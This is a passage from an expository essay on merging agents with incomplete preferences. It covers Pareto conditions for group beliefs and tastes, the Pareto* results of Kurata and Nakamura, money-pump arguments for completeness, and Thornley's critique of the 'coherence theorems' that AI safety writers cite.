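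Different weights could make the merger accept this bet, but they would not solve the general problem. The second partner is indifferent between C and a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, since both are worth 6 to him. To the first partner, C is worth 6 and the lottery 4, so bets on the weather with these two prizes matter only to him. The merger must rank those bets as he does, so if it gives him any weight, it must put the chance of rain at 80%. By the same argument, if it gives the second partner any weight, it must put the chance at 20%. It can therefore satisfy the Pareto condition only by ignoring one partner and adopting the other's preferences.

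Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published a result of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved others in the 1990s. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, recover it as a special case of a theorem that allows incomplete beliefs. In their model, the merger and each member have preferences of the kind Bewley described, with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. If the members' tastes satisfy Independent Prospects for sure outcomes, the merger satisfies Pareto preference exactly when two conditions hold. Its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, and every distribution in its set must also belong to the set of each member with a positive weight.

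So allowing the merger to have gaps in its beliefs does not help the two partners, because no probability of rain is acceptable to both, but gaps in the members' own beliefs can help. Danan and colleagues imagine that the French government puts the chance of severe global warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, while the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. A European merger that gives weight to both may use only probabilities from 40% to 50%, so its beliefs are more precise than either government's.

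The theorem gives members with precise beliefs a great deal of influence. If the British government were certain that the probability was 45%, the merger would have to use exactly 45% or give Britain no weight. That could give members a reason to exaggerate their certainty.

### Giving up beliefs or giving up unanimity

The impossibility also depends on the merger having a single utility function. If the partnership acts only on shared preferences, it accepts the bet and respects every unanimous preference by construction. Its utility set pairs each partner's tastes with that partner's own beliefs. The partnership then leaves A and B unranked even without uncertainty.

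A complete merger can also satisfy the Pareto condition by adding up the partners' expected utilities, each calculated with that partner's own beliefs. It values the bet at 8 + 8 = 16 and C at 12. But this amounts to maximising 0.8u₁ + 0.2u₂ if it rains and 0.2u₁ + 0.8u₂ if it does not, so the merger gives more weight to the first partner in wet weather and to the second in dry weather. It has no beliefs separate from its tastes. Baucells and Samet describe the dilemma as a choice between satisfying the Pareto condition without group beliefs and keeping group beliefs but violating the condition.

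Mongin blames the Pareto condition, as do Itzhak Gilboa, Samet and David Schmeidler. According to Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), they think the condition gives weight to spurious unanimity, in which differences in belief offset differences in taste. The partners agree to bet only because they disagree about both the weather and which outcome is better. If they agreed on the chance of rain, whatever it was, at least one of them would prefer C.

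This is a weaker reason to disregard their agreement if the merger only has to act on their preferences, because both partners would object when it turned down the bet. A merger that keeps its own beliefs in such a case must be willing to overrule its members for reasons none of them accepts.

Danan and colleagues (2016) propose restricting the Pareto condition to common-taste options, whose possible outcomes, and lotteries over those outcomes, all members rank in the same way. The bet on A and B does not qualify. If there are two sure outcomes that all members strictly rank in the same order, the restricted condition still requires the merger's utility function to be a weighted sum, but the merger's probabilities can be any weighted averages of probabilities that some member finds plausible. In the climate example, the merger may use any probabilities from 10% to 60%, even if the French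 range shrinks to 10% to 30% and no longer overlaps with the British one.

The partners' merger may now consider every chance of rain from 20% to 80%. Suppose outcome D is worth 5 to each partner, and an offer gives C if it rains and D if it does not. Both partners and the merger prefer this offer to a lottery with a 10% chance of C and a 90% chance of D. If the lottery instead gives equal chances of C and D, the first partner prefers the offer and the second prefers the lottery, so the merger has a gap that neither partner has.

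The restricted condition permits such gaps but does not require them, since the merger could put the chance of rain at exactly 50% and have complete preferences. Danan and colleagues see an advantage in a wider range because it leaves the merger more options that it may reasonably choose and lets it choose among them more or less cautiously. Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues had already proposed in 2014 that a planner should use the whole range. As *Robust Social Planning* (2025) explains, they were concerned that behavioural biases might have distorted people's beliefs in different ways. Their planner prefers one policy to another only if the first is better on every weighted average of the individuals' beliefs, so its ranking is incomplete.

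Kurata and Nakamura (2026) point out in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that spurious unanimity can arise even between members with the same set of beliefs. They study the dual of the Pareto condition, under which the merger must not weakly prefer p to q if no member does. Suppose both partners find every chance of rain from 20% to 80% plausible. The first does not weakly prefer C to the bet, because the bet is worth 8 to him if the chance is 80%. Nor does the second, because the bet is worth 8 to him if the chance is 20%. The dual condition therefore forbids the merger from weakly preferring C to the bet. But with equal weights, the merger values C at 12 and the bet at 10 at every plausible chance of rain, so it strictly prefers C. Kurata and Nakamura show that in most cases the dual condition forces the merger to adopt a single member's tastes.

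## Must the merger keep its members' gaps?

Pareto preference never requires a merger to have gaps. As Danan and colleagues point out, the merger's preferences can be complete even if every member's are incomplete. Suppose two members have the fame-and-love preferences, with t from 1/2 to 2. Neither can rank five units of fame against four of love. A merger that values every bundle at x + y respects every preference the members have, but it also prefers the five units of fame to the four of love, which neither member does.

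The further conditions from McCarthy and colleagues also allow this merger. Strict Pareto holds because 1 lies strictly inside the members' range. The condition on gaps applies only when one member has a gap and all the others have a weak preference, which can't happen when two members have identical preferences. These conditions can therefore require a merger to have a gap that only one member has, but not a gap that all of them have.

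### Agreement that includes the undecided

Kurata and Nakamura think that Pareto preference overlooks a kind of agreement. Suppose some members strictly prefer q to p and the rest have a gap between them. Pareto preference requires nothing here, because the members do not all prefer q. But they do agree that p is not at least as good as q, since none of them weakly prefers it. Their dual of the Pareto condition, which they call Pareto*, tells the merger to respect this agreement:

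if no member weakly prefers p to q, then neither does the merger.

In their companion paper on beliefs, Kurata and Nakamura compare the undecided members to voters who abstain because they lack confidence in their own comparison of the options. They argue that abstaining still signals that a person has some reason not to call one option better than the other.

Suppose Fay's range is from 1/2 to 1 and Lou's is from 1 to 2. If someone offers 1.5 units of love for one unit of fame, Lou favours the trade and Fay has no preference. A merger that values every bundle at x + y/2 satisfies Pareto preference but turns the trade down, because it values 1.5 units of love at only 0.75 units of fame. Neither Fay nor Lou weakly prefers to turn down the trade. Under Pareto*, the merger must either favour the trade or have a gap.

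Pareto* adds very little if everyone's preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences strictly prefers q to p whenever it does not weakly prefer p to q, so the condition only requires the merger to share unanimous strict preferences.

### What the merger may not leave out

Suppose we choose one utility function from each member's set. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, under a condition explained below, the merger satisfies Pareto* if and only if, whichever functions we choose, the merger's set contains a weighted sum of them plus a constant. No weight may be negative, at least one must be positive, and the weights may differ from one choice of functions to the next.

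Kurata and Nakamura use the same weighted sums as Danan and colleagues, but to limit what the merger's set may leave out rather than what it may contain. They also study a weaker condition, Non-Reversal, which requires that the merger not weakly prefer q to p if every member strictly prefers p to q.

| Condition | What the merger's utility set must be like |
|---|---|
| Pareto preference | Every function in it is a weighted sum of some combination |
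| Pareto* | It contains a weighted sum of every combination |
| Non-Reversal | At least one function in it is a weighted sum of at least one combination |

The last row assumes that every utility set contains only Aumann utilities, which is always possible with finitely many outcomes. For Fay and Lou, Non-Reversal requires only that some rate in the merger's range lie strictly between 1/2 and 2. A merger with the range from 1 to 10 meets this requirement, although it has a gap over giving up one unit of love for three of fame, a trade that both members favour. Non-Reversal therefore allows a merger to lack preferences that its members share, as long as it does not reverse them.

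One half of the theorem on Pareto* is easy to prove. If no member weakly prefers p to q, then each member has at least one utility function that gives q a higher value than p. The merger's set contains a weighted sum of this combination of functions. That sum also gives q a higher value than p, so the merger does not weakly prefer p to q.

For the other half, suppose the merger's set contains no weighted sum of some combination. As in the earlier proofs, a flat boundary separates the combination's weighted sums from the merger's functions. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is a change in probabilities that raises expected utility under every function in the combination but under none of the merger's. If the lottery that makes all outcomes equally likely is changed slightly in this direction, no member weakly prefers the original lottery to the changed one, but the merger does,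 which violates Pareto*.

The theorem assumes a no-conflict pair, which is a pair of outcomes where one is better than the other on every function in every member's set. For Fay and Lou, a unit of each good and nothing are such a pair. Without this assumption, two members could have complete and exactly opposite preferences. Whenever one of them did not weakly prefer p to q, the other would, so Pareto* would never apply. Any merger would then satisfy Pareto*, including one whose preferences had nothing to do with either member's.

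Pareto* alone also allows far too many gaps, since a merger with a gap between every two different lotteries trivially satisfies it. The two conditions are most useful together, because Pareto* sets a lower limit on the merger's gaps and the other condition sets an upper limit.

### Three pairs of members

A weighted sum of x + s·y and x + t·y can have any rate between s and t. So Pareto* requires that, for every rate s in Fay's range and every rate t in Lou's, the merger's range include at least one rate between s and t, inclusive.

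Suppose one member's range is from 1/2 to 1 and the other's is from 1 to 2, so both consider t = 1 reasonable. If we choose x + y from each of them, every weighted sum is a multiple of x + y, so the merger's range must include 1. Pareto* requires nothing more, because 1 lies between any of Fay's rates and any of Lou's. The merger may have complete preferences, but only if it values every bundle at x + y.

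We can also see this from the trades. Lou favours giving up a unit of fame for slightly more than a unit of love, and Fay has a gap, so a complete merger must favour the trade too, which rules out any rate below 1. Fay favours giving up a unit of love for slightly more than a unit of fame, and Lou has a gap, which rules out any rate above 1. Pareto preference alone would allow any rate from 1/2 to 2.

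Now suppose Lou becomes less certain and considers every rate from 3/4 to 2 reasonable. Both members then consider every rate from 3/4 to 1 reasonable, so the merger's range must include all of those rates. In a trade of one unit of fame for 1.2 units of love, the love is worth 0.9 units of fame at t = 3/4 and 1.2 at t = 1, so both members have a gap. Neither member weakly prefers accepting or refusing the trade, so under Pareto* the merger must not weakly prefer either option, which means that no complete merger of these two members satisfies Pareto*.

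In the last case, both members have the whole range from 1/2 to 2. Pareto* requires the merger's range to include all of it, and Pareto preference forbids anything outside it. So the merger must have exactly its members' preferences, and a merger that uses only x + y violates Pareto*.

Kurata and Nakamura prove both consequences in general. If a utility function belongs to every member's set, then under Pareto* it also belongs to the merger's set, up to a change of scale. If all members have the same set, then under Pareto* and Pareto preference the merger has that set too. Harsanyi's theorem already guarantees this for complete members who share one utility function, as long as the merger is not indifferent to everything. Under the rules of Danan and colleagues, the guarantee no longer holds once the members have gaps, and Kurata and Nakamura count this against those rules.

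| Fay's range | Lou's range | Pareto* requires the merger's range to include | Complete merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | only at t = 1 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 3/4 to 2 | everything from 3/4 to 1 | none |
| 1/2 to 2 | 1/2 to 2 | everything from 1/2 to 2 | none |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 3/2 to 2 | at least one rate from 3/4 to 3/2 | any rate from 3/4 to 3/2 |

In the last row, the members share no rate, which leaves the merger more freedom than in any other row. If a trade breaks even at a rate between 3/4 and 3/2, one member favours it and the other opposes it, so Pareto* does not apply. Pareto* restricts a complete merger most when its members are undecided about the same things.

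### When a complete merger is possible

If every member has a gap between lotteries p and q, then no member weakly prefers either to the other. Pareto* then implies that the merger doesn't either, so it also has a gap between them. A merger with complete preferences can therefore satisfy Pareto* only if no pair of lotteries is a gap for all its members.

A condition weaker than Pareto* is enough for this conclusion. Kurata and Nakamura define Pareto Incomparability as the condition that the merger has a gap wherever all its members do. Pareto Incomparability follows from applying Pareto* in both directions, much as Pareto indifference follows from Pareto preference. In the first case above, where Fay's range ends at 1 and Lou's begins there, they share no gaps, so Pareto Incomparability allows a complete merger to use any rate from 1/2 to 2. But if a merger already satisfies Pareto preference,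 Pareto Incomparability has the same effect as Pareto* in the second and third cases. Someone who wants the merger to fill a gap that all its members share must therefore reject this weaker condition too.

Its general consequences are harder to state. Kurata and Nakamura take two functions from each member, as in bi-utilitarianism, and show that the merger's set must contain a weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights on the first functions and non-positive weights on the second. This condition is only necessary, and it holds only if all the chosen functions and the constant function are linearly independent, which takes at least five outcomes for two members. The result doesn't apply to Fay and Lou, because all their valuations are combinations of x and y.

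The absence of shared gaps is enough for a complete merger if everyone's preferences have the same form as Fay's and Lou's. It is not enough in general. Consider three outcomes and three ways of valuing them:

| Valuation | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| h | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Member 1 finds the valuations f and g reasonable, member 2 finds g and h reasonable, and member 3 finds h and f reasonable. Each member also finds all averages of their two valuations reasonable. No pair of lotteries is a gap for all three members, because every two of f, g and h would have to rank the lotteries in opposite orders. That is impossible with only two lotteries, since either two of the valuations rank the same lottery higher or at least one ranks them equally.

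But Pareto* still rules out a complete merger. For each pair of outcomes among J, K and L, one member has a preference and the other two have gaps, so a complete merger must adopt that member's preference. Member 3 prefers J to K, member 1 prefers K to L, and member 2 prefers L to J. These preferences form a cycle, so the merger would violate transitivity. Adding a fourth outcome with value 0 under all three valuations gives the members a no-conflict pair and leaves the cycle in place.

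The theorem allows a complete merger if and only if the merger's single utility function can be written as a weighted sum of the members' functions for every way of choosing one function from each member. This is much stronger than requiring it for only one such choice.

A single decided member can remove all the shared gaps. Suppose a thousand members have the range from 1/2 to 2, and one more member values every bundle at x + y. The last member has no gaps, so the group has no shared gaps and a complete merger becomes possible. That merger has to value every bundle at x + y, because everyone finds that valuation reasonable. It therefore follows the decided member wherever the other thousand have gaps. So if the members know that the merger will be complete and satisfy Pareto*, each of them has a reason to pretend to be more decided than they are.

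The rules that Danan and colleagues derived for every possible group are stricter. Under them, the merger can have complete preferences only if every member with a nonzero weight does. Because these rules include every selection of the members' functions, they also satisfy Pareto* if some member has a positive weight. For Fay and Lou in the first case, they never give a single rate, although Pareto* allows t = 1 alone.

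For beliefs, the full Pareto* condition is too strong because it usually makes the merger adopt one member's tastes. Kurata and Nakamura therefore restrict it to common-taste options. In the climate example, the French range is 10% to 50% and the British range is 40% to 60%. The restricted condition requires the merger's range to include everything from 40% to 50%, so the merger cannot settle on one probability. If the French range shrinks to 10% to 30%, the merger may settle on any single probability from 30% to 40%. In general, a single distribution satisfies the condition exactly when it is a weighted average of the distributions in every combination that takes one plausible distribution from each member.

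### What an undecided member asks of the merger

Kurata and Nakamura's argument from abstention supports one part of Pareto* better than the other. People who abstain usually leave the decision to those who vote, which is a good reason for the merger not to side against Lou when Lou favours a trade and Fay has no preference. The argument supports less well the requirement that the merger stay undecided when neither has a preference, because someone still has to fill the office when nobody votes.

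The merger also has to act. If it is offered five units of fame or four of love, it will end up with one or the other whether or not it has a preference. Kurata and Nakamura acknowledge that a society sometimes needs complete preferences. Filling a gap that its members share overrides nobody, because the merger keeps every preference they have. Filling the gap could also spare the merger the losses that gaps can cause over a series of trades.

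Defenders of Pareto* can reply that the merger then acts on preferences that none of its members has. If two members both have the range from 1/2 to 2, their preferences give no reason to pick one rate in that range over another. But the merger prefers the five units of fame under x + y and the four units of love under x + 1.5y, so whoever picks the rate decides what the members get.

This is a real objection to giving someone else the power to pick, but it does not show that completing the gap harms the members. Suppose the merger uses x + y and holds four units of love. It would trade them for five units of fame, even if it had to give up half a unit of fame to do so, and end up with 4.5. Neither member wants this exchange, but neither opposes it. The members have a stronger complaint if the merger must also tell others what they want, as in a negotiation, because it would report an exchange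 rate that they do not have.

A compromise is to apply Pareto* only when at least one member has a strict preference. A complete merger of Fay and Lou would still have to use t = 1 in the first case. In the second, it could use any rate strictly between 3/4 and 1, and in the third, any rate strictly between 1/2 and 2. It would then fill shared gaps, but only with a rate that both members find reasonable. Even so, a complete merger is not always possible. In the example with J, K and L, one member has a strict preference in each of the three comparisons, so the same cycle arises.

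The merger can also keep its incomplete preference and add a second, complete ranking for making decisions, an option Kurata and Nakamura discuss for beliefs. This ranking might score each option by its lowest expected utility over all the probabilities the merger finds plausible. Suppose two members who care only about money both put the chance of rain between 1/6 and 2/3. They can have either £4 or four tickets that each pay £3 if it rains. The tickets' total expected value is between £2 and £8, so the second ranking scores them at £2 and puts the £4 first.

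Both members have a gap here, so the ranking violates even the restricted form of Pareto*. Kurata and Nakamura note that it can satisfy a weaker version, which considers only preferences that still hold after both options are mixed with any third option. The preference for the £4 does not. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each option is replaced by four tickets that pay £3 each if it stays dry. The option with the rain tickets is then worth £6 whatever the chance of rain, while the £4 becomes a gamble worth as little as £4. The cautious ranking now favours the option with the rain tickets, so although it is complete, it violates independence.

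This method works badly for gaps in tastes. The members' doubts about the rain leave the value of a pound unchanged, so the lowest values are comparable. But for the fame-and-love agent, each utility function has its own arbitrary scale. If a unit of fame always counts as 1, four units of fame are worth 4 and four units of love are worth at least 2, so the cautious ranking favours fame. If a unit of love always counts as 1, the numbers are reversed and the ranking favours love. The merger would have to choose a unit, and its members' preferences give it no reason to pick either one.

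## How gaps can be exploited, and how much can be lost

A merged agent that keeps its members' gaps will sometimes have to choose between options when it prefers neither. A single such choice cannot hurt it, because neither option is worse than the other, but a series of them can, because gaps are not transitive. Decision theorists study such losses using money pumps, which are sequences of offers that are each acceptable by the agent's preferences but together leave it with something worse than it could have kept.

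### Two pumps that permit a loss

Suppose the fame-and-love agent has ten units of fame. Someone offers her ten units of love for them and tells her that, if she accepts, he will then offer nine units of fame for the love. Her preferences permit both trades, but making both leaves her with one less unit of fame than she started with. Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997, and Gustafsson (2022) calls it the single-souring pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A souring of an option is a version that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same.

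In the single-sweetening pump, the later offer is eleven units of fame instead of nine. If she refuses to trade her fame for love, she keeps (10, 0) and loses nothing she had, but she misses the chance to get (11, 0), which she strictly prefers.

Neither pump is forcing, because at every step her preferences also permit the choice that avoids the loss. In the souring pump she may keep the fame, or accept the love and stop there. In the sweetening pump she may accept both trades.

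In Gustafsson's opening example of cyclic preferences, by contrast, a newly hired professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving him with A again and $60 poorer. A professor who knew about all the offers in advance could avoid this by stopping at C.

Gustafsson therefore constructs another pump, which works even on an agent that looks ahead. An exploiter asks an agent with the same cyclic preferences to pay a small fee to keep A. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer to swap A for B, and if the agent refuses that too, to swap A for C. The agent knows that it would accept the last swap because it prefers C to A, so it would accept B to avoid C. But it prefers keeping A and paying the fee to getting B, so it pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing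 every offer, but its preferences required each choice that led it to pay.

Gustafsson thinks non-forcing pumps make poor exploitation schemes because the victim may stop halfway, in which case the exploiter has merely swapped love for fame. But an exploiter who values every bundle at x + y loses nothing if the victim stops at (0, 10) and gains a unit if the victim continues.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

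To show that completeness is a requirement of rationality, Gustafsson needs a forcing pump. He first argues that the single-souring pump shows something about how an agent with gaps must choose:

1. Accepting both trades is irrational, because she would knowingly pay a unit of fame for what she could have kept for free.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. Otherwise the agent would have done nothing wrong at any moment.
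3. The trade from (0, 10) to (9, 0) is not irrational. Under a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, only the options she can still reach matter to her choice. By then (10, 0) is gone, and she has no preference between the two bundles that remain.
4. So if she makes both trades, her mistake was to give up (10, 0).
5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later. Giving up (10, 0) is therefore irrational even if she would have stopped at (0, 10).

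The resulting rule of precaution forbids an agent to give up an option for a later choice between a soured version of it and another option, unless she prefers that other option to the original. This rule protects her from the single-souring pump, but it also lets an exploiter force a loss on her. Suppose she holds (10, 0) and knows she will face up to four offers, which end as soon as she accepts one.

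| Offer | Bundle offered for (10, 0) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 0) | must accept |
| 2 | (8, 0) | may accept or refuse |
| 3 | (0, 10) | must accept |
| 4 | (0, 9) | may accept or refuse |

She reasons backwards from offer 4, where she might end up with either (10, 0) or (0, 9). At offer 3, refusing (0, 10) could therefore leave her with (0, 9), which has less love, and she does not prefer the alternative, (10, 0), to (0, 10). She must therefore accept under the rule of precaution. At offer 2, she is effectively choosing between (8, 0) and (0, 10), and she has a gap between them. At offer 1, refusing (9, 0) could leave her with (8, 0) and could not lead to anything she prefers to (9, 0). So she must accept (9, 0), although she could have kept (10, 0) by refusing all four offers.

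Gustafsson needs three more assumptions to conclude that her preferences are irrational. The first is that preferences are irrational if they force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, however unlikely, since being rational should not depend on luck. The second is that this sequence of offers is possible. The third is that if a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other. This third assumption holds for any agent with a utility set on the closed reading. On Evren's open reading it fails at the edge of a gap, but such an agent also has gaps away from the edge, which are enough for the pump. Gustafsson adds that repeating the scheme can raise the stakes, so that the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid a long series of smaller payments.

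The argument is valid, but the rule of precaution does not follow from her preferences over lotteries. Suppose that at offer 3 she gives probability p to keeping (10, 0) at offer 4, and otherwise expects to take the soured love, (0, 9). At t = 1/2, refusing is worth 10p + 4.5(1 − p) and accepting is worth 5, so refusing is better if p is more than 1/11. At t = 2, accepting is always better. So unless she is fairly sure that she would take the soured love, she has a gap between refusing and accepting. If she were indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the slight risk of (0, 9) would be enough to make her prefer accepting, but she is not indifferent between them.

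Gustafsson can reply that his derivation of the rule assumes nothing about how likely she is to choose either way. His reply then depends on the derivation's premises, especially Decision-Tree Separability. He defends that premise by treating the abandoned option as a sunk cost. She can no longer get (10, 0) back, so it should not affect how she compares (0, 10) with (9, 0). But if her preferences give her no reason to pick either bundle, she loses nothing by choosing between them on the basis of what she gave up earlier.

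For Gustafsson, an agent's preferences are complete if it has a way of ranking any pair of options when the need arises, even if it hasn't considered every pair beforehand. A calculator can similarly add any two numbers without storing all the sums. For a merged agent, a formula such as x + y would be enough.

### The other axioms

The theorems about incomplete preferences drop completeness but keep transitivity and independence. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for those two axioms rely on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. This violates transitivity, but the pump that makes an agent with cyclic preferences pay doesn't work here, because this agent does not have to take C over A at the end. Gustafsson rules out such preferences by appealing to completeness, which he has already defended. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*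 (2016), he had argued that the pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate, as on Broome's view that "better than" is vague.

The problem also affects independence, because Gustafsson assumes transitivity when he defends the version of independence that expected utility theory needs. Without completeness, he is left with only his argument against cycles, including those that combine strict preference with indifference. So anyone who accepts incomplete preferences needs another reason to accept the full axioms of transitivity and independence.

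An agent that fills the gaps in its preferences can sometimes still be exploited. The cautious ranking from the previous section, which scores options by their lowest expected utility, is complete but ambiguity-averse, meaning it penalises options whose probabilities are unclear. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that under general conditions such agents will also give up, for no gain, what they could have kept. A merger that completes its preferences to avoid being pumped should make them satisfy independence.

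### Thornley's challenge

Writers on AI safety have often used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers argue that advanced systems would avoid dominated strategies and will therefore maximise expected utility.

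In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, denies that any such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility to their axioms and does not mention dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem also derives expected utility from axioms, but it constructs the agent's probabilities too. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent can lose money for certain by betting on inconsistent probabilities, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

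On Thornley's account, only money-pump arguments remain, and they rest on premises that one can doubt. Gustafsson claims that abandoned options do not affect which choices are rational. Thornley points out that predicting what an advanced AI system will do requires a different premise, that abandoned options won't in fact affect its choices. But the system could easily be built to remember the options it has turned down and avoid choosing anything worse than one of them, and an agent with gaps can do this without acting against its preferences.

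In the comments on the post, one critic replied that theorems of this kind do exist. If an agent sets a price on every switch from one state of the world to another, and it never loses money over a cycle of switches, then its preferences provably contain no cycle. But the critic agreed that pricing every switch already assumes completeness, so the theorem does not help against an agent with gaps.

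Another objection was that Thornley had attacked a stronger claim than most authors intended. In some of the passages he quotes, the losses explicitly arise only in certain situations, which may never occur. An AI system might also maximise expected utility everywhere except in some trivial matter, which would technically refute the claim without making the system any less dangerous. This is a good reply if the gaps are trivial, but a merged agent's gaps tend to lie where its members disagree, and those may be the most important choices it faces.

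A more fundamental criticism is that decision theory describes behaviour, so an agent that avoids pumps by remembering its past choices has complete preferences in practice. But behaviour can reveal a gap, as the small improvement argument shows. If an agent trades (10, 0) for (0, 10) and later refuses to trade (0, 10) for (11, 0), it was not indifferent between the first two bundles, because an indifferent agent would have accepted any improvement on (10, 0).

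Thornley is right about the theorems, and his main claim still holds despite these replies. Incomplete preferences alone do not guarantee a loss. How much an agent loses depends on how it chooses when it has no preference.

### How much an agent can lose

A short-sighted agent that accepts every trade its preferences permit can go from (10, 0) to (0, 10), then to (9, 0), (0, 9), (8, 0) and so on. In each trade the agent gains more than half as many units as it gives up, so the fame-and-love preferences permit it. The agent stops after seventeen trades, at (0, 2), because the next trade would give it only one unit of fame for two units of love, which is not more than half.

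It stops there only because the offers come in whole units. With fractional offers, an exploiter can take more than nine-tenths of the agent's holdings in four trades, moving it from (10, 0) to (0, 5.1), then to (2.6, 0), (0, 1.31) and finally (0.66, 0).

The possible loss depends on the ratio between the agent's lowest and highest rates. If t ranges from a to b, trading fame for love and back can leave the agent with any fraction of its fame above a/b. The table gives the lower limits on what an exploiter could leave an agent that starts with ten units of fame.

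| Range of t | After one round trip | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4/5 to 5/4 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1/2 to 2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An agent that tosses a coin over each permitted trade is not much safer if the exploiter can repeat each offer until the agent accepts. He then needs about 34 offers on average to complete all seventeen trades. If he leaves at the first refusal, the agent completes all seventeen only once in about 131,000 attempts.

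The agent would avoid these losses if it accepted only trades it strictly prefers. John Wentworth has proposed this status-quo rule for agents with incomplete preferences. Every trade under the rule is an improvement, so the agent never ends up with something worse than it held before. But it can miss gains of any size. If the only way from (10, 0) to (1000, 0) goes through (0, 10), a short-sighted agent following this rule keeps its ten units of fame.

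Foresight solves this problem, because the agent can predict that it would accept (1000, 0) once it held (0, 10), and so treat the trade for (0, 10) as a way of getting (1000, 0). But foresight does not help if every step stays inside a gap. For example, the offers might lead from (10, 0) to (0, 19), (37, 0), (0, 73) and finally (145, 0). The agent would refuse the final trade, because 145 units of fame are slightly less than twice 73 units of love. Knowing this, it has no reason to move from (37, 0) to (0, 73), and the same reasoning rules out each earlier trade. It keeps ten units of fame when it could have had 145.

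### A loss that neither member would suffer alone

The same thing can happen to a merger whose members both have complete preferences. Suppose one member values every bundle at x + y/2 and the other at x + 2y. They own their fame and love jointly, and each can veto any trade. The merger then has the same gaps as the fame-and-love agent, and it follows the status-quo rule.

| Trade | Value to the member at t = 1/2 | Value to the member at t = 2 | Veto by |
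|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) for (0, 19) | 10 → 9.5 | 10 → 38 | t = 1/2 |
| (0, 19) for (37, 0) | 9.5 → 37 | 38 → 37 | t = 2 |
| (37, 0) for (0, 73) | 37 → 36.5 | 37 → 146 | t = 1/2 |
| (0, 73) for (145, 0) | 36.5 → 145 | 146 → 145 | t = 2 |

Either member would gain a lot from these offers if he acted alone and with foresight. The member at t = 1/2 would accept them all and end up with (145, 0). The member at t = 2 would stop at (0, 73), which is worth 146 to him. Together they get nothing, because each vetoes a trade that would leave him slightly worse off, knowing that the other will veto the next one. Both would do far better if they could bind themselves to accept the whole series.

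Without vetoes, the members can lose what they already have. Suppose either member can make a trade he favours without the other's consent, and neither looks ahead. The member at t = 2 swaps (10, 0) for (0, 10), because he values the first at 10 and the second at 20. The member at t = 1/2 then swaps (0, 10) for (9, 0), because he values the first at 5 and the second at 9. Both now value what they own at 9 instead of 10, and they can repeat such trades until little is left. An exploiter couldn't do this to either member alone, since a member with a single rate never accepts a series of trades that leaves him worse off.

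Merging may expose members who already have gaps to larger losses. Fay's rates run from 1/2 to 1 and Lou's from 1 to 2, so in a round trip each can lose at most half of what they have. If their merger uses the whole range from 1/2 to 2, it can lose up to three-quarters. A merger that values every bundle at x + y loses nothing this way, and it satisfies both Pareto preference and Pareto*.

This also shows that Gustafsson's second step is less convincing for a group. If one person's series of choices leaves her worse off by her own standards, we naturally look for the mistaken one. But when different members control different choices, as in the series of vetoes, each may do what is best for him given what the others will do, and the result can still be worse for everyone.

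### Exploiters and chance offers

An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences well enough to choose the right offers, and has to control which offers it gets. Gustafsson's argument requires only that this be possible, however rare. But someone designing a merged agent has to consider how likely exploitation is, and most of the offers the agent receives will probably come from people who are not trying to exploit it.

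Suppose the fame-and-love agent can trade at a market rate that varies randomly. On each of two days, a unit of fame is equally likely to exchange for 1.5 units of love or for two-thirds of a unit. Trading in either direction at either rate falls within her gaps. If she starts with (10, 0) and makes every permitted trade, she ends up with 4.4 units of fame in the worst case, 22.5 in the best, and 10 in the other two cases. An exploiter who could set the rate would give her the worst case every time, but when the rate is random, the worst case happens only a quarter of the time and she ends up with about 11.7 units of fame on average.

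The market does not money-pump her, but she still loses out because of the gaps in her preferences. An agent that values every bundle at x + y would trade away fame only when each unit brings 1.5 units of love, and would take fame back only when it can get each unit for two-thirds of a unit of love.

| Way of choosing | Expected fame | Expected love | Value at t = 1/2 | Value at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
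| refuse all trades (status-quo rule) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| accept every permitted trade | 11.7 | 0 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| maximise x + y | 8.1 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 23.1 |

Before the first day, she strictly prefers the prospect of the agent that maximises x + y, because it is better at every t in her range. Both of her ways of choosing waste opportunities, either by ignoring good rates or by accepting bad ones, though nobody has exploited her in this case.

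In the debate over Thornley's post, a critic argued that an agent that may meet many different offers by chance must settle its preferences in advance or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley answered that an agent with complete preferences can also end up with less than other choices would have brought it. That is true of any single outcome, but in the market example one prospect is already worse than another before anyone knows what the rates will be. The agent in that example still has no reason to fill the gaps in her preferences, because she could plan in advance to sell fame only at the high rate and buy it back only at the low one, and her preferences permit every step of that plan.

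## Decision rules that avoid sure loss and keep the gaps

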